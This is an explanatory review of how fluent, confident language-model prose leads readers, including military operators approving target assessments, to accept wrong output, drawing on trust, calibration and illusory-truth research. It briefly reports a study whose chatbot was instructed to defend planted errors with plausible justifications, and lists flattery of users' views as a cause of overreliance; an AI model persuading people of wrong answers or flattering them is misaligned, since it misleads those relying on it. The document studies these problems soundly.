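# Fluent and confident wording as a cause of overreliance on language models, and what it means for military operators

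## Trust, reliance and how overreliance is measured

Overreliance on an artificial intelligence (AI) system means accepting its output when that output is wrong. Researchers have studied it for decades, mostly with systems that gave a short recommendation such as a label or a score. A language model instead writes out its advice. It is a program trained on large amounts of text, and it generates an answer one word or word fragment at a time, predicting each from the words before it. Its answers usually read like the work of a competent writer whether or not they are correct, and the reader has to judge the content through the writing.

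Some of those readers may be military operators, meaning people who command, supervise or approve the actions of a military system, or who act on its reports. An operator might receive a target assessment, which identifies an object or person, gives the grounds for the identification and states whether an attack is permissible. Or the operator might receive a document that sets out several courses of action (alternative plans for carrying out a mission) and recommends one. Fluent and confident wording could lead operators to accept such documents when they should not. Most of the relevant experiments tested civilians on quiz or medical questions, so it matters exactly what each one measured.

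### Trust is an attitude, reliance is an act

A common definition of trust in automation comes from John Lee and Katrina See, who in 2004 called it "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues adopt that definition in *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022; XAI means explainable AI) and conclude that trust, as an attitude, should be measured by questionnaire and reliance, as behaviour, by observation. In one trust questionnaire, printed in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), people rate statements such as "I trust the AI" and "I can depend on the AI" on a seven-point scale. Reliance is what a person does with the output, such as accepting an answer without checking it, and an experimenter can count how often that happens.

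Overreliance and its opposite, underreliance (rejecting output that is right), are both behaviours. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation instead of searching for evidence oneself, and experimenters have also looked for it in military personnel. It is one explanation of overreliance, not a synonym for it. A reader who checks carefully but still misses a mistake has overrelied without automation bias. If a system happens to be right every time, a reader who never checks it has not overrelied.

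Trust scores often do not predict what people will do. In a 2003 study by Mary Dzindolet and colleagues, cited by Scharowski and colleagues, people rated some automated decision aids as more trustworthy than others but were equally likely to rely on all of them. Students in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), a study based on interviews and think-aloud sessions, trusted human experts more than AI but relied more on AI, which the researchers attributed partly to the social barriers to asking a person. A survey, *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023), found the same mismatch between self-reported trust and behaviour in several experiments.

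Workload, self-confidence and the risk attached to a task all affect reliance separately from trust. An operator who tells a survey that the software is untrustworthy may still approve its assessments if they arrive faster than anyone can check them. Scharowski and colleagues describe the link between trust and reliance as probabilistic, meaning that trust makes reliance more likely but does not guarantee it.

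The trust questionnaire most common in AI research also has a problem, because its total score combines two attitudes, trust and distrust. In *To Trust or Distrust AI*, Scharowski, Perrig and Brühlmann (2024) had 1,485 people watch interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy AI and rate them using this questionnaire. The answers fitted two scales, one for trust and one for distrust, rather than the single scale its designers had proposed.

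### Counting what a reader accepts

Suppose a language model answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. A reader, who does not know which, accepts or rejects each answer.

| | Reader accepts | Reader rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer is right | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| Answer is wrong | 15 | 5 | 20 |

Overreliance is the share of wrong answers that the reader accepts, here 15 out of 20, or 75%. Underreliance is the share of right answers that the reader rejects, here 4 out of 80, or 5%. Simpler figures obscure these rates. This reader accepts 91 answers in all, but so would someone who accepted all 80 right answers and only 11 wrong ones, with overreliance of 55%. Counting correct verdicts can also be misleading. The reader makes 81, by accepting 76 right answers and rejecting 5 wrong ones, but accepting every answer unread would have scored 80.

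The rates also separate the reader's habits from the quality of the model, which has changed quickly. If a newer model got 95 answers right and the reader's habits stayed the same, about four mistakes would get through instead of 15, with overreliance still at 75%. But the reader's habits might change. In their review, *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) argue that mistakes become harder to spot as systems improve, because the output around them looks more convincing. This is plausible, but they argue for it rather than measure it.

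A count of acceptances does not distinguish a reader who already believed the wrong answer from one who gave up a correct answer. Most experimenters therefore ask for the person's own answer first, then show the machine's, then allow a revision. Suppose the reader above had independently made the same mistake as the model on 9 of the 20 wrong answers and had been right on the other 11. If the reader kept those 9 answers and switched to the model's answer in 6 of the other cases, the total is still 15 acceptances. But the model's text can have changed the outcome in only those 6 cases, so the reader gave up a correct answer 6 times out of 11, or 55%.

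*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured reliance against the correctness of the advice, and 20 of them collected a first answer in this way. The participants were lay people or crowd workers in 20 of the 22, often working on tasks outside their expertise. For numerical estimates, the usual measure is the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves from their first estimate towards the machine's figure, as a fraction of the distance between the two. Someone who first estimates 40, reads the machine's figure of 60 and settles on 55 has a weight of advice of 0.75.

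The measures above assume that a person accepts or rejects an output whole, but people rarely treat prose that way. If a mission plan contains a sound route and a wrong fuel estimate, a commander may adopt the route and question the estimate. Ibrahim and colleagues raise the harder case of a reader who agrees with the model's argument but does not follow its recommendation; it is unclear whether that reader relied on the model. They suggest, among other things, measuring how much of the model's text remains in the final version and planting errors to see which ones people catch.

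In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured overreliance by planting errors in a chatbot's material. They gave 77 participants from two universities a chatbot built on GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, and three kinds of task with 15-minute limits: ranking survival items for the moon or the desert, summarising a 700-word article on sneezing, and planning a trip to Copenhagen. The chatbot's material contained 11 false details for the article and 20 for the trip, and the overreliance score was the share of these that remained in the participant's final text. For the ranking task, the chatbot gave a wrong ranking, and participants did worse with its help than they did alone.

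The experimenters also logged clicks, scrolling, typing and pasting, and grouped similar stretches of activity to see which went with high overreliance scores. In the trip task, heavy overreliers pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, without editing. The others pasted one to three times a minute and sometimes revised the text. In the quiz, heavy overreliers went back to the chatbot for each item, while the others read its answer and then ranked the items themselves. In the article and trip tasks, the high-overreliance groups never spent time early on reading the instructions. In the summaries, those groups moved large blocks of text, while careful users changed particular words.

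In the fifth pattern, nine participants in the quiz paused, typed questions to the chatbot and adopted its answer anyway. One reported, "I discussed with it the reasons for my disagreement, and it convinced me." A reader who hesitates may therefore still accept a chatbot's answer. However, the experimenters probably made this pattern more likely by instructing the chatbot to defend its errors with plausible justifications.

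Liu and colleagues present the patterns as correlations. They acknowledge that the time limit may have caused some of the hurried behaviour and that they have too little data for a predictive model. Their participants overrelied on fluent text, but the experiment did not vary the chatbot's style, so its results do not show whether participants would have overrelied less on clumsy text.

### Confidence: calibration and discrimination

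Many experiments ask readers how likely they think an answer is to be right, which is a finer measure than whether they accept it. Calibration is the match between these confidence ratings and the actual share of correct answers. If a reader is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers they rate at 80% are right. Discrimination is the ability to give correct answers higher confidence than incorrect ones. Both concepts also apply to a model's confidence in its own answers. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compares readers and models side by side and calls the difference in their calibration the calibration gap.

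The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the answers into bins by confidence, say 80 to 90% and 90 to 100%, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, with larger bins counting for more:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\left|\mathrm{conf}_m - \mathrm{acc}_m\right|$$

Here $n_m$ is the number of answers in bin $m$, $N$ is the total number of answers, and $\mathrm{conf}_m$ and $\mathrm{acc}_m$ are the average confidence and the share correct in that bin. A score of zero means that the two match in every bin. The formula drops the sign of each gap, so a poor score alone does not show whether a reader is too sure or not sure enough.

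For discrimination the measure is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly picked right answer gets more confidence than a randomly picked wrong one. One compares every right answer with every wrong answer:

$$\mathrm{AUC} = \frac{1}{N_R N_W}\sum_{i=1}^{N_R}\sum_{j=1}^{N_W}\left[I(C_i > C_j) + \tfrac{1}{2}I(C_i = C_j)\right]$$

$N_R$ and $N_W$ are the numbers of right and wrong answers, $C_i$ and $C_j$ are the confidence ratings, and $I$ is 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. A perfect score is 1, and guessing would give 0.5. The second term counts a tie as half, which is the usual practice. Steyvers and colleagues leave this term out of their printed formula, and without it someone who gave every answer the same rating would score 0.

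A reader can do well on one measure and badly on the other. For example, two imaginary readers might see the 100 answers from before, 80 of which are right.

| | Confidence in each right answer | Confidence in each wrong answer | ECE | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader A | 80% | 80% | 0 | 0.5 |
| Reader B | 95% | 85% | 0.21 | 1 |

Reader A knows the model's overall record but nothing about any particular answer. Reader B is more confident in every right answer than in any wrong one, but is still far too sure of the wrong answers (0.2 × 0.85 = 0.17 of the error) and slightly too unsure of the right ones (0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04, the rest of the error). Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, a psychology methods paper, describe the same distinction in people judging their own answers, who can have high overall confidence but a poor ability to tell good performance from bad.

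The difference matters to anyone who must approve documents one at a time. Reader A can say that about 20 of the 100 are wrong, but not which ones. Reader B could catch every mistake by checking the 20 with the lowest ratings, but may well accept all 100 unless B knows to treat 85% as a warning. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) likewise says that users misread the scores a model reports when calibration is poor, and that the scores carry no information when there is no discrimination. Fleming and Lau point out that the same person tends to have a higher AUC on an easy task than on a hard one. Comparing the AUCs of two groups of readers therefore means little unless their questions were about equally difficult.

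### Where wording sits among the causes

Ibrahim and colleagues group the causes of overreliance by where they arise. Some come from the model: human-like language, flattery of the user's existing views and expressions of certainty. Others come from the surrounding system, such as its interface, its explanations and whether anything slows the user down. The rest come from the user, including limited time and attention, experience and cognitive biases. According to the review, three judgements by the user underlie these causes: whether the model is right, whether the user would do better unaided, and what is at stake. Wording mainly affects the user's judgement of whether the model is right.

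Wording is thus one possible cause of overreliance among several, and overreliance can occur without it. A tired reader may accept a dull, hedged report without checking it. The review includes a count of overreliance among 1,339 entries in a public database of AI incidents, but that count covers all kinds of AI and does not isolate the effect of style. The review also concedes that the documented harms from language models are often isolated cases, and attributes this partly to a lack of good measures. That may be right, but a lack of measures does not show how common the problem is.

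Showing that wording causes overreliance requires evidence that readers treat the same answer differently when only the wording changes. Three features of a text could have this effect. The first is ease of reading, which matters through what psychologists call processing fluency, or how easy the text feels to take in. This varies by reader, so the same report can be easy for an analyst and hard for a newcomer. The second is expressed confidence, which is how sure the wording sounds, whatever probability the model assigns to its answer. The third is explanation, meaning the reasons given for the answer.

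These features usually appear together. In the invented sentence "The vehicle is certainly a rocket launcher, because its length and wheelbase match the type," deleting "certainly" lowers the expressed confidence and changes nothing else. Deleting everything after the comma removes the explanation but also makes the sentence shorter and easier to read. An experiment has to vary one feature while holding the others fixed, which even careful designs only partly achieve.

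Steyvers and colleagues combined three levels of certainty ("I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure", "I am sure") with three lengths to make nine versions of an answer. In the longer versions, a model told to sound unsure often added reasons for its doubt, so the explanation changed along with the confidence. Only the shortest versions, which had a median of nine words and gave no reasons, come close to differing only in certainty.

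## Processing fluency: why text that reads easily is taken as true

Psychologists measured how ease of reading affects belief decades before people could ask language models questions. They found that people are somewhat more likely to judge a statement true when it is easy to take in, even if the ease has nothing to do with its content. Almost all of these experiments used single sentences, often trivia, and most experimenters made a sentence easier by showing it twice rather than by improving its wording. A page of a language model's prose is rather different, so applying these findings to it requires some care.

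### Ease depends on the reader as well as the text

Researchers often measure processing fluency, or how easy a text feels to read, by asking readers. In *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT*, Anderl, Klein and colleagues (2024) had people rate on seven-point scales how comprehensible, easy, clear and effortful a text was to understand. Anderl and colleagues list simple words, large type and strong contrast between text and background among the things that make processing easier.

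The fluency of prose, by contrast, is a property of the text. Prose is fluent when its grammar is correct and its sentences connect. Fluent prose is usually easy to process, but some readers can also process poor prose easily. For example, a specialist may understand a log entry full of abbreviations at a glance.

Familiarity, the sense of having met something before, is a common cause of processing fluency, because a second reading takes less effort than the first. Clear black type is another cause, since it makes even an unfamiliar sentence easier to read.

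Eloquence is different from processing fluency, because rare words and long, balanced sentences can impress readers while making a text harder to process. Much of what people call polish in a model's answers, such as a formal tone, tidy headings and a complete-looking list of points, may reflect eloquence or thoroughness as much as ease of reading. An experiment that compares "polished" with "unpolished" text therefore does not necessarily test processing fluency.

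### How ease turns into belief

In the usual account, a reader feels that a sentence is easy to process but does not notice why. The ease may come from clear type or an earlier encounter with the sentence. When the reader then has to decide whether the sentence is true, they credit the feeling to the sentence itself, which psychologists call misattribution. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* explains that this happens so readily because people are more sensitive to their feelings than to what produced them. An easily processed claim therefore tends to "feel right" whatever made it easy.

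The fluency heuristic is the shortcut of treating ease of reading as a sign of truth. It has some basis, since a coherent argument is easier to follow than an incoherent one, and a claim heard from several independent people is more likely to be right than one that nobody else has made. The shortcut fails when the ease comes from something unrelated to truth, as it does with a language model, which writes smoothly whether or not it is right.

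The shortcut can also influence judgment most when the reader has little else to go on. Experimenters usually choose statements that participants are unlikely to know, so that they have to judge by feel. Readers who know the subject might be expected to use that knowledge instead, and researchers have also studied whether they do.

### Repetition, print contrast and long words

Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino published the founding experiment in 1977. They asked college students to rate the validity of 60 plausible statements on a seven-point scale in each of three sessions, held two weeks apart. Twenty statements appeared in every session, and the other 40 were new each time. Some statements were true and some were false. *That's just like, your opinion, man*, a later study of the same effect, gives "Divorce is found only in technically advanced societies" as an example of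 a false one. The average rating of the repeated statements rose from 4.2 to 4.6 and then to 4.7, while the ratings of the new ones stayed level. Repetition raised the ratings of both true and false statements.

The illusory truth effect is the tendency to judge repeated statements as truer than new ones. In *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026) pooled 182 studies of the effect, published between 1977 and 2025, with 31,184 participants. They measured it with Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the difference between the average ratings of repeated and new statements divided by the standard deviation of the ratings. After correcting for the tendency of small studies to report large effects, they estimated *g* at 0.37, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.30 to 0.44.

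That is a small effect. If ratings of new and repeated statements follow bell curves of the same width, a randomly picked repeated statement gets a higher rating than a randomly picked new one about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if repetition did nothing. But the effect persists among people of differing cognitive ability, when experimenters pay people for accuracy, and when more than a week separates the two readings (0.25). It was smaller for news headlines (0.17) than for ordinary statements (0.41), perhaps because people read headlines more warily.

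Pooling the studies does not fully correct for weaknesses in the literature. An earlier review, cited by Ye and colleagues, found that 96% of studies of the effect reported a statistically significant result, which suggests that researchers left many nonsignificant results unpublished. Ye and colleagues also had some concerns about the risk of bias in 139 of the 182 studies, mostly because the researchers had not registered their plans in advance. The effect was not significantly different in the other 43, so loose methods are unlikely to account for all of it.

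Repetition does more than make a sentence easier to read. According to a rival explanation, the referential theory, a statement feels true when the concepts in it connect coherently in the reader's memory, and each repetition strengthens those connections. Both explanations could be partly right. If the referential theory accounts for some of the gain, the 0.37 overstates the effect of ease alone. Experiments that leave out memory and change only how a sentence looks are better tests of that effect, but there are far fewer of them.

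Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz reported the best-known experiment on reading ease and judgements of truth in 1999. They presented statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" on a white background, in colours that were either easy or hard to read against it. People judged the hard-to-read statements true at about the rate expected from guessing, and the easy-to-read statements true significantly more often than that. Few readers would have known the answer, so the experiment shows an effect on near-guesses, not on firm beliefs.

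Many students admit to using complicated vocabulary to appear clever, but Daniel Oppenheimer found in 2006 that it can have the opposite effect. In one experiment he took personal essays from applicants to graduate programmes in English and replaced many of the words with longer synonyms from a thesaurus. Readers were less willing to admit the applicants whose essays he had complicated. Readers also thought an author less intelligent when they read a more complex translation of a passage by Descartes, or a text in a hard-to-read font.

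Oppenheimer's readers judged the writer, while participants in the other experiments judged whether statements were true. Still, an operator who thinks well of a source will probably give its claims more credit. Oppenheimer's experiments also show that eloquence and ease of reading can conflict. The longer words may have looked more learned, but readers thought less of the writer for using them.

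### Readers who know better

This effect can occur even when readers know the relevant facts. In the first experiment of *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* (2015), Lisa Fazio and colleagues found that repetition raised belief in false statements even when they contradicted what a participant knew. The researchers checked each participant's knowledge afterwards.

*A Simple Method for Comparing Complex Models* re-analyzes their second experiment, in which 39 participants answered "true" or "false" to 176 statements. Half the statements were true, half concerned facts that most people know, and half had already appeared in an earlier phase of the experiment. The question was whether people consult their knowledge first and rely on how easy a statement is to process only when they find nothing, or whether that ease can determine their answer before they consult their knowledge.

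Let $k$ be the chance that a reader retrieves the correct fact, $f$ the chance that the reader goes by ease, and $b$ the chance of guessing "true" when neither happens. For a false statement, the chance of answering "true" is then

$$P_{\text{knowledge first}} = (1-k)\,[\,f + (1-f)\,b\,]$$

$$P_{\text{ease first}} = f + (1-f)(1-k)\,b$$

Suppose that $k$ is 0.6 and $b$ is 0.5. When ease has no effect ($f = 0$), both formulas give a 20% chance of a wrong "true". If repetition raises $f$ to 0.2, that chance rises to 24% when knowledge comes first and to 36% when ease comes first. The difference is largest for a reader who is certain to retrieve the fact ($k = 1$), who never errs under the first formula but errs a fifth of the time under the second.

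The ease-first model fitted the answers better. Fazio and colleagues concluded that people sometimes go by ease even when they have the relevant knowledge, and called this knowledge neglect. Knowledge still cuts the error rate under both formulas in the example above, since a reader with none ($k = 0$) would answer "true" 60% of the time. Ye and colleagues note that repetition does not reliably make extremely implausible statements seem truer. The errors at issue are plausible ones that a knowledgeable reader could have caught by stopping to think.

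### What weakens or reverses the effect

If ease of reading is only a cue to truth, people should be able to learn a different meaning for it. Christian Unkelbach tested this in 2007 by having people practice judging statements, with feedback, in a set where the easy-to-read ones were false and the hard-to-read ones were true. Afterwards they were less inclined to believe easy-to-read statements. He proposed that people ordinarily trust ease because, in their experience, easy statements have more often been true.

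In principle, someone who keeps finding mistakes in a model's smooth writing could learn to distrust smooth writing. Unkelbach's participants found out immediately whether they were right, but a person who acts on a model's summary may never learn that it was wrong, or may learn too late to connect the error with the style. Distrusting all smooth writing would also not be much of an improvement, because the reader would then reject correct answers too.

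The account depends on misattribution, so it also matters whether readers notice why a text is easy or hard to read. Oppenheimer had some readers judge a text from a printer that was low on toner. The cause of the difficulty was obvious, and these readers overcorrected for it, rating the author as more intelligent than readers of a clean copy did. Smooth prose is harder to notice than faint print, and readers rarely ask why a paragraph was easy to read.

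In the pooled analysis, the size of the illusory truth effect varied with what participants did when they first encountered a statement. It was 0.10, with a confidence interval that includes zero, when they judged the statement's truth, 0.42 when they did an unrelated task, and 0.47 when they only read or listened. Ye and colleagues suggest that the early judgement brings relevant knowledge to mind, so people rely less on ease of processing later. The protection seems to last only about two days.

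General warnings that some of the statements were false made no detectable difference, but cues about particular statements did. When experimenters marked a statement as false, by correcting it, attributing it to an unreliable source or opening it with words such as "it is unlikely that", people afterwards tended to rate it as less true than a new statement. The average effect across such cues was −0.18. Labels such as "disputed" had no reliable effect of their own, but there were only five estimates for labels and seven for openings that expressed doubt, so the ranking of the methods could easily change.

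The effect may also depend on contrast with the surrounding material. Newman, Garry and colleagues (2015), in *Truthiness and Falsiness of Trivia Claims Depend on Judgmental Contexts*, studied photographs that illustrate a claim without giving evidence for it, such as a bowl of macadamia nuts beside a claim about their botanical family. People judged claims with such photographs true more often than claims without them, but only when they saw both kinds in the same session. The difference disappeared when one group saw only claims with photographs and another saw only claims without. The researchers took this to mean that people respond to material that is easier to process than they expected, not to ease itself.

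If that holds for prose, ease of reading might stop affecting the judgement of someone who reads only one model's documents, because they have no rougher writing to compare them with. Someone who compares a model's report with a colleague's hurried notes would be more susceptible. None of the experiments below tests this with model text, and there is too little evidence on repetition to help. Only five of the 366 estimates that Ye and colleagues pooled come from studies in which separate groups saw repeated and new statements. Those five average 0.17, with an interval from −0.28 to 0.61.

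A 2007 study by Adam Alter and colleagues gives some support to making documents deliberately hard to read. They gave 40 Princeton students three puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Of the students who read the puzzles in clear type, 90% got at least one wrong, compared with 35% of those who read them in small, faint italics. Alter and colleagues proposed that difficulty in reading prompts people to think harder and check their first answer before giving it.

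Andrew Meyer and colleagues (2015) pooled the original experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it, covering more than 7,000 people, and found that the faint type had no effect on the number of correct answers. They also found no benefit among more or less able participants, on screen or on paper, or in any of the settings they compared. People took slightly longer with the faint type, but they apparently spent the extra time making out the letters.

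Reber and Schwarz found that clear type makes a statement seem truer. Alter and colleagues made a different claim, that unclear type makes people reason better. The failure of that claim does not undermine the finding that ease affects judgements of truth.

### What experiments with model text have found

None of the studies that follow measures how much overreliance comes from reading ease alone. That would require comparing overreliance on easy and hard versions of the same model answers, with claims, expressed confidence and length unchanged. The studies instead vary whole answers, formats or tone, so the small effects in the older literature are the best available guide to the size of the effect.

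The most widely quoted figures come from *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues, 2023). The researchers took 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions, and put them to the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. They found incorrect information in 52% of its answers. That model is now several generations old, so the figure is no guide to current ones. A smaller study in the same paper tested readers. In it, 12 programmers compared ChatGPT's answers with human ones, in 56 pairs, and could search the web and run the code.

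When a ChatGPT answer was incorrect, the programmers failed to notice 39% of the time. When the researchers asked those who had missed an error what might have misled them, 7 of the 12 mentioned logical explanations and comprehensive, easy-to-read solutions. Six blamed their own lack of expertise, although the researchers found no significant relation between expertise in the topic and missing an error.

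Overall, the programmers preferred the human answers 65% of the time and rated them as more correct, more concise and more useful. They preferred ChatGPT's answers the other 35% of the time, and 77% of those answers were wrong. The 77% figure is hard to interpret by itself, because if most of the ChatGPT answers in the study were wrong, most of the preferred ones would be wrong too, whatever their style.

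Kabir and colleagues did not hold content constant. The two answers in a pair came from different authors and often proposed different solutions. In an automated word count of a separate set of 2,000 pairs, ChatGPT used about 24% more words expressing cause and 10% fewer tentative words than the human writers, so explanation and expressed confidence varied along with polish. The only evidence that ease of reading mattered is the programmers' own explanations after they had made a mistake, and people are not very good at identifying what swayed them.

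Another comparison on the same website had the opposite result. In *An empirical study of ChatGPT-3.5 on question answering and code maintenance* (2023), the researchers themselves judged the answers to 130 questions and preferred ChatGPT's for 97 of them, or 75%, mainly for readability, comprehensiveness and informativeness. Here too, the answers differed in content. The gap between 35% and 75% suggests that a preference for model text depends heavily on who is judging and by what standard. Readable text will do well when readability is one of the criteria, so this result is little evidence about whether readability misleads people who are trying to judge correctness.

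In two experiments with 1,222 participants in total, Anderl and colleagues presented identically worded texts in different formats. The texts were short and covered general-knowledge topics such as appendicitis or the sinking of the Titanic. Some participants saw them as a page from an online encyclopaedia, some saw a video of ChatGPT typing out the answer, and some heard them from the voice assistant Alexa. Half of each person's texts were accurate, and the rest contained planted errors, including contradictions that a careful reader could detect without knowing the subject. For example, one text advised making loud noises on meeting a wolf, so as not to be noticed.

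People believed the conversational versions more than the static page and were worse at telling accurate from inaccurate texts. This was clearest for the voice assistant. The evidence for typed chat is weaker, because its readers were significantly worse at telling the texts apart than readers of the static page in the second experiment but not in the first. Removing the brand names ChatGPT, Alexa and Wikipedia made no difference. Yet participants rated online encyclopaedias as the most trustworthy of the sources in general, so here again the trust people stated did not match how they treated a particular text.

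Ease of reading does not explain these results. On the seven-point fluency scale, the typed chat averaged 5.95 and the static page 5.97 in the first experiment, and 5.77 and 5.90 in the second; neither difference was significant. The voice assistant scored lowest for ease both times, yet it was believed most in the first experiment, the reverse of what the fluency heuristic predicts. The conversational versions did differ from the page in how strongly participants felt they were dealing with an intelligent being, which averaged 3.72 for typed chat and 2.49 for the page in the first experiment.

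In the experiments, people who found the texts easier also tended to find them more credible. That fits the heuristic, but Anderl and colleagues did not directly vary how easy the texts were, and they caution that something else could explain the correlation. A person who is satisfied with a text may rate it highly on every scale. Participants also only watched or listened, so the experiments do not show how people react to answers to their own questions.

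The conversational effect apparently extends to conversations between people. Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero (2026), in *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums*, showed 405 people in Poland, mostly students and mostly women, four health claims as a news article, a ChatGPT conversation or a forum post. Credibility ratings for the two true claims were about the same in every format. The two false claims, one being that most people with high blood pressure need no medication, averaged 2.17 out of 5 in the article, 2.56 in the chat and 2.83 in the forum.

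The researchers suggest that the fluency of a chatbot's answers may hide their errors, but their experiment gives little support for this. They kept the information and length as similar as they could across formats and did not measure ease of reading. The forum post, which did not look machine-written, increased belief in the false claims the most. The formats also differed in presentation, since the article had a photograph and the forum post came from a username that suggested health expertise. The experiment used only two false claims, so the results might also depend on which claims were chosen.

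A chatbot's tone can affect whether people accept its answer, even when the answer stays the same. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six difficult multiple-choice questions, such as which country has the most forest per person, and either a warm or a neutral chatbot. The chatbot answered three questions correctly and three incorrectly, and the experimenters randomised which ones it got wrong. Participants could look up anything they liked. They agreed with the wrong answers more often when the chatbot was warm. Whether they checked an answer depended mainly on their existing attitudes to chatbots, and some always checked while others never did. However, a friendly answer is not necessarily easier to read, so this too is evidence about style in a broad sense and not about processing fluency.

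The study that comes closest to varying polish alone is *LLM or Human?* (Akpinar, Avula and colleagues, 2026). The researchers showed 69 readers with a background in machine learning or related subjects three abstracts for the same paper: the original, written before ChatGPT's release; a rewrite of the original by Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta; and an abstract the same model generated from the paper's full text. The rewrite is the useful comparison because its content should be close to the original's, although a rewrite can add or drop a detail. The version generated from the full text could differ in substance as well as style.

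When the researchers disclosed who or what had written each abstract, readers chose the rewritten version 55% of the time. Without that disclosure, readers' choices did not differ significantly among the three versions. If smoother prose were enough to win readers over, they should have favored the rewritten abstracts in both conditions, and most strongly when they had only the text to judge by. Readers could not tell the versions apart better than chance, and some of their comments show that they considered more than the wording. They often complained that an abstract, polished or not, gave no numbers to support its results.

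Only 33 readers did not know who had written the abstracts, so a modest preference for the rewritten ones could have gone undetected. These readers also chose the abstract they liked best, and the abstracts contained no planted errors to test whether they would notice false claims. Readers might like two versions of an accurate summary equally and still be more likely to overlook a false claim when the wording is smoother.

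## Why a model's wording says little about whether it is right

The way developers train language models tends to make them produce polished text whether or not the facts are right, so polish is little evidence that a model's report is accurate. Readers can often reasonably judge a human analyst's report partly by how well it is written, because an analyst who has the facts and enough time will usually write clearly, while one who is guessing or in a hurry is more likely to leave gaps and muddled sentences.

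### Polish as evidence

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change a belief. For a polished report it is

$$\Pr(\text{right}\mid\text{polished})=\frac{\Pr(\text{polished}\mid\text{right})\,\Pr(\text{right})}{\Pr(\text{polished}\mid\text{right})\,\Pr(\text{right})+\Pr(\text{polished}\mid\text{wrong})\,\Pr(\text{wrong})}$$

All the figures in this example are invented. Suppose that 80% of reports are correct, whoever wrote them. A human writer's report is polished in 80% of the cases where it is correct and in 40% of the cases where it is wrong. A polished report from this writer is then correct with probability

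$$\frac{0.80\times0.80}{0.80\times0.80+0.40\times0.20}=\frac{0.64}{0.72}\approx 0.89$$

A language model writes nearly all its reports in polished prose, whether they are right or wrong. Suppose 80% of its reports are correct, and that 98% of the correct ones and 97% of the wrong ones are polished. The probability that a polished report is correct is then 0.784/0.978, or still about 80%, so the polish gives the reader almost no evidence that the report is right.

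| | Human writer | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct reports that are polished | 80% | 98% |
| Wrong reports that are polished | 40% | 97% |
| Chance that a polished report is correct | 89% | 80% |
| Chance that an unpolished report is correct | 57% | 73% |
| Share of all reports that are unpolished | 28% | 2% |

The ratio between the top two rows shows how useful polish is as a sign that a report is correct. The human's correct reports are twice as likely to be polished as the wrong ones, while for the model the ratio is 1.01. A reader who trusts the model's polished reports as much as the human's will expect about 11 in 100 to be wrong, when 20 are.

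A reader of the model's reports also loses rough wording as a warning sign. Of every 100 reports the human writes, 28 are unpolished, and these include 12 of the 20 that are wrong, so checking them first would catch most of the mistakes. The model writes only about two unpolished reports in 100, and nearly all its mistakes are in the other 98.

The model could still be at least as accurate as the human. If 95% of its reports were correct, a polished one would be correct about 95% of the time, but the reader would have to learn that from the model's record, not its style. The example also assumes that polish and accuracy go together in human writing, which is truer of some writers than others; a practised propagandist, for instance, would have a ratio much like the model's.

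### Form is easier to learn than fact

In pretraining, the first stage of its training, a model learns to predict text. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why this produces well-formed text more reliably than true statements. Three of its four authors work at OpenAI. The paper defines a hallucination as a plausible falsehood and traces it to the difference between things that follow a pattern and things that do not.

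Language models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns that recur throughout their training text. Birthdays follow no such pattern, so a model has little from which to learn someone's birthday if it appears in that text only once or never. The model can still learn that a sentence about a birthday needs a date, so it tends to write a well-formed sentence with the wrong date.

To make this precise, Kalai and colleagues compare writing a statement with the easier task of judging whether a given statement is valid. Imagine a test in which half the statements are valid and the other half are errors drawn at random. One can turn any model into a judge by counting a statement as valid when the model gives it more than a certain probability. They then prove that

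$$\text{err}\;\geq\;2\cdot\text{err}_{\text{judge}}-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta$$

Here $\text{err}$ is the share of the model's own output that is wrong, and $\text{err}_{\text{judge}}$ is the share of the test statements that it misjudges. $|V|$ and $|E|$ are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, and $\delta$ measures one kind of miscalibration and is normally small after pretraining. The middle term is also small for birthdays, because there are 364 wrong dates for each right one. A model that misjudges 10% of statements about birthdays should therefore get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong when it writes such statements itself.

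According to Kalai and colleagues, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining should invent at least about 20% of the birthdays it gives. This assumes an idealised case where the facts are arbitrary and each can be written in only one way. The researchers also stress that a finished system need not make such errors, since one that answered only what it could look up, and otherwise replied "I don't know", would make none.

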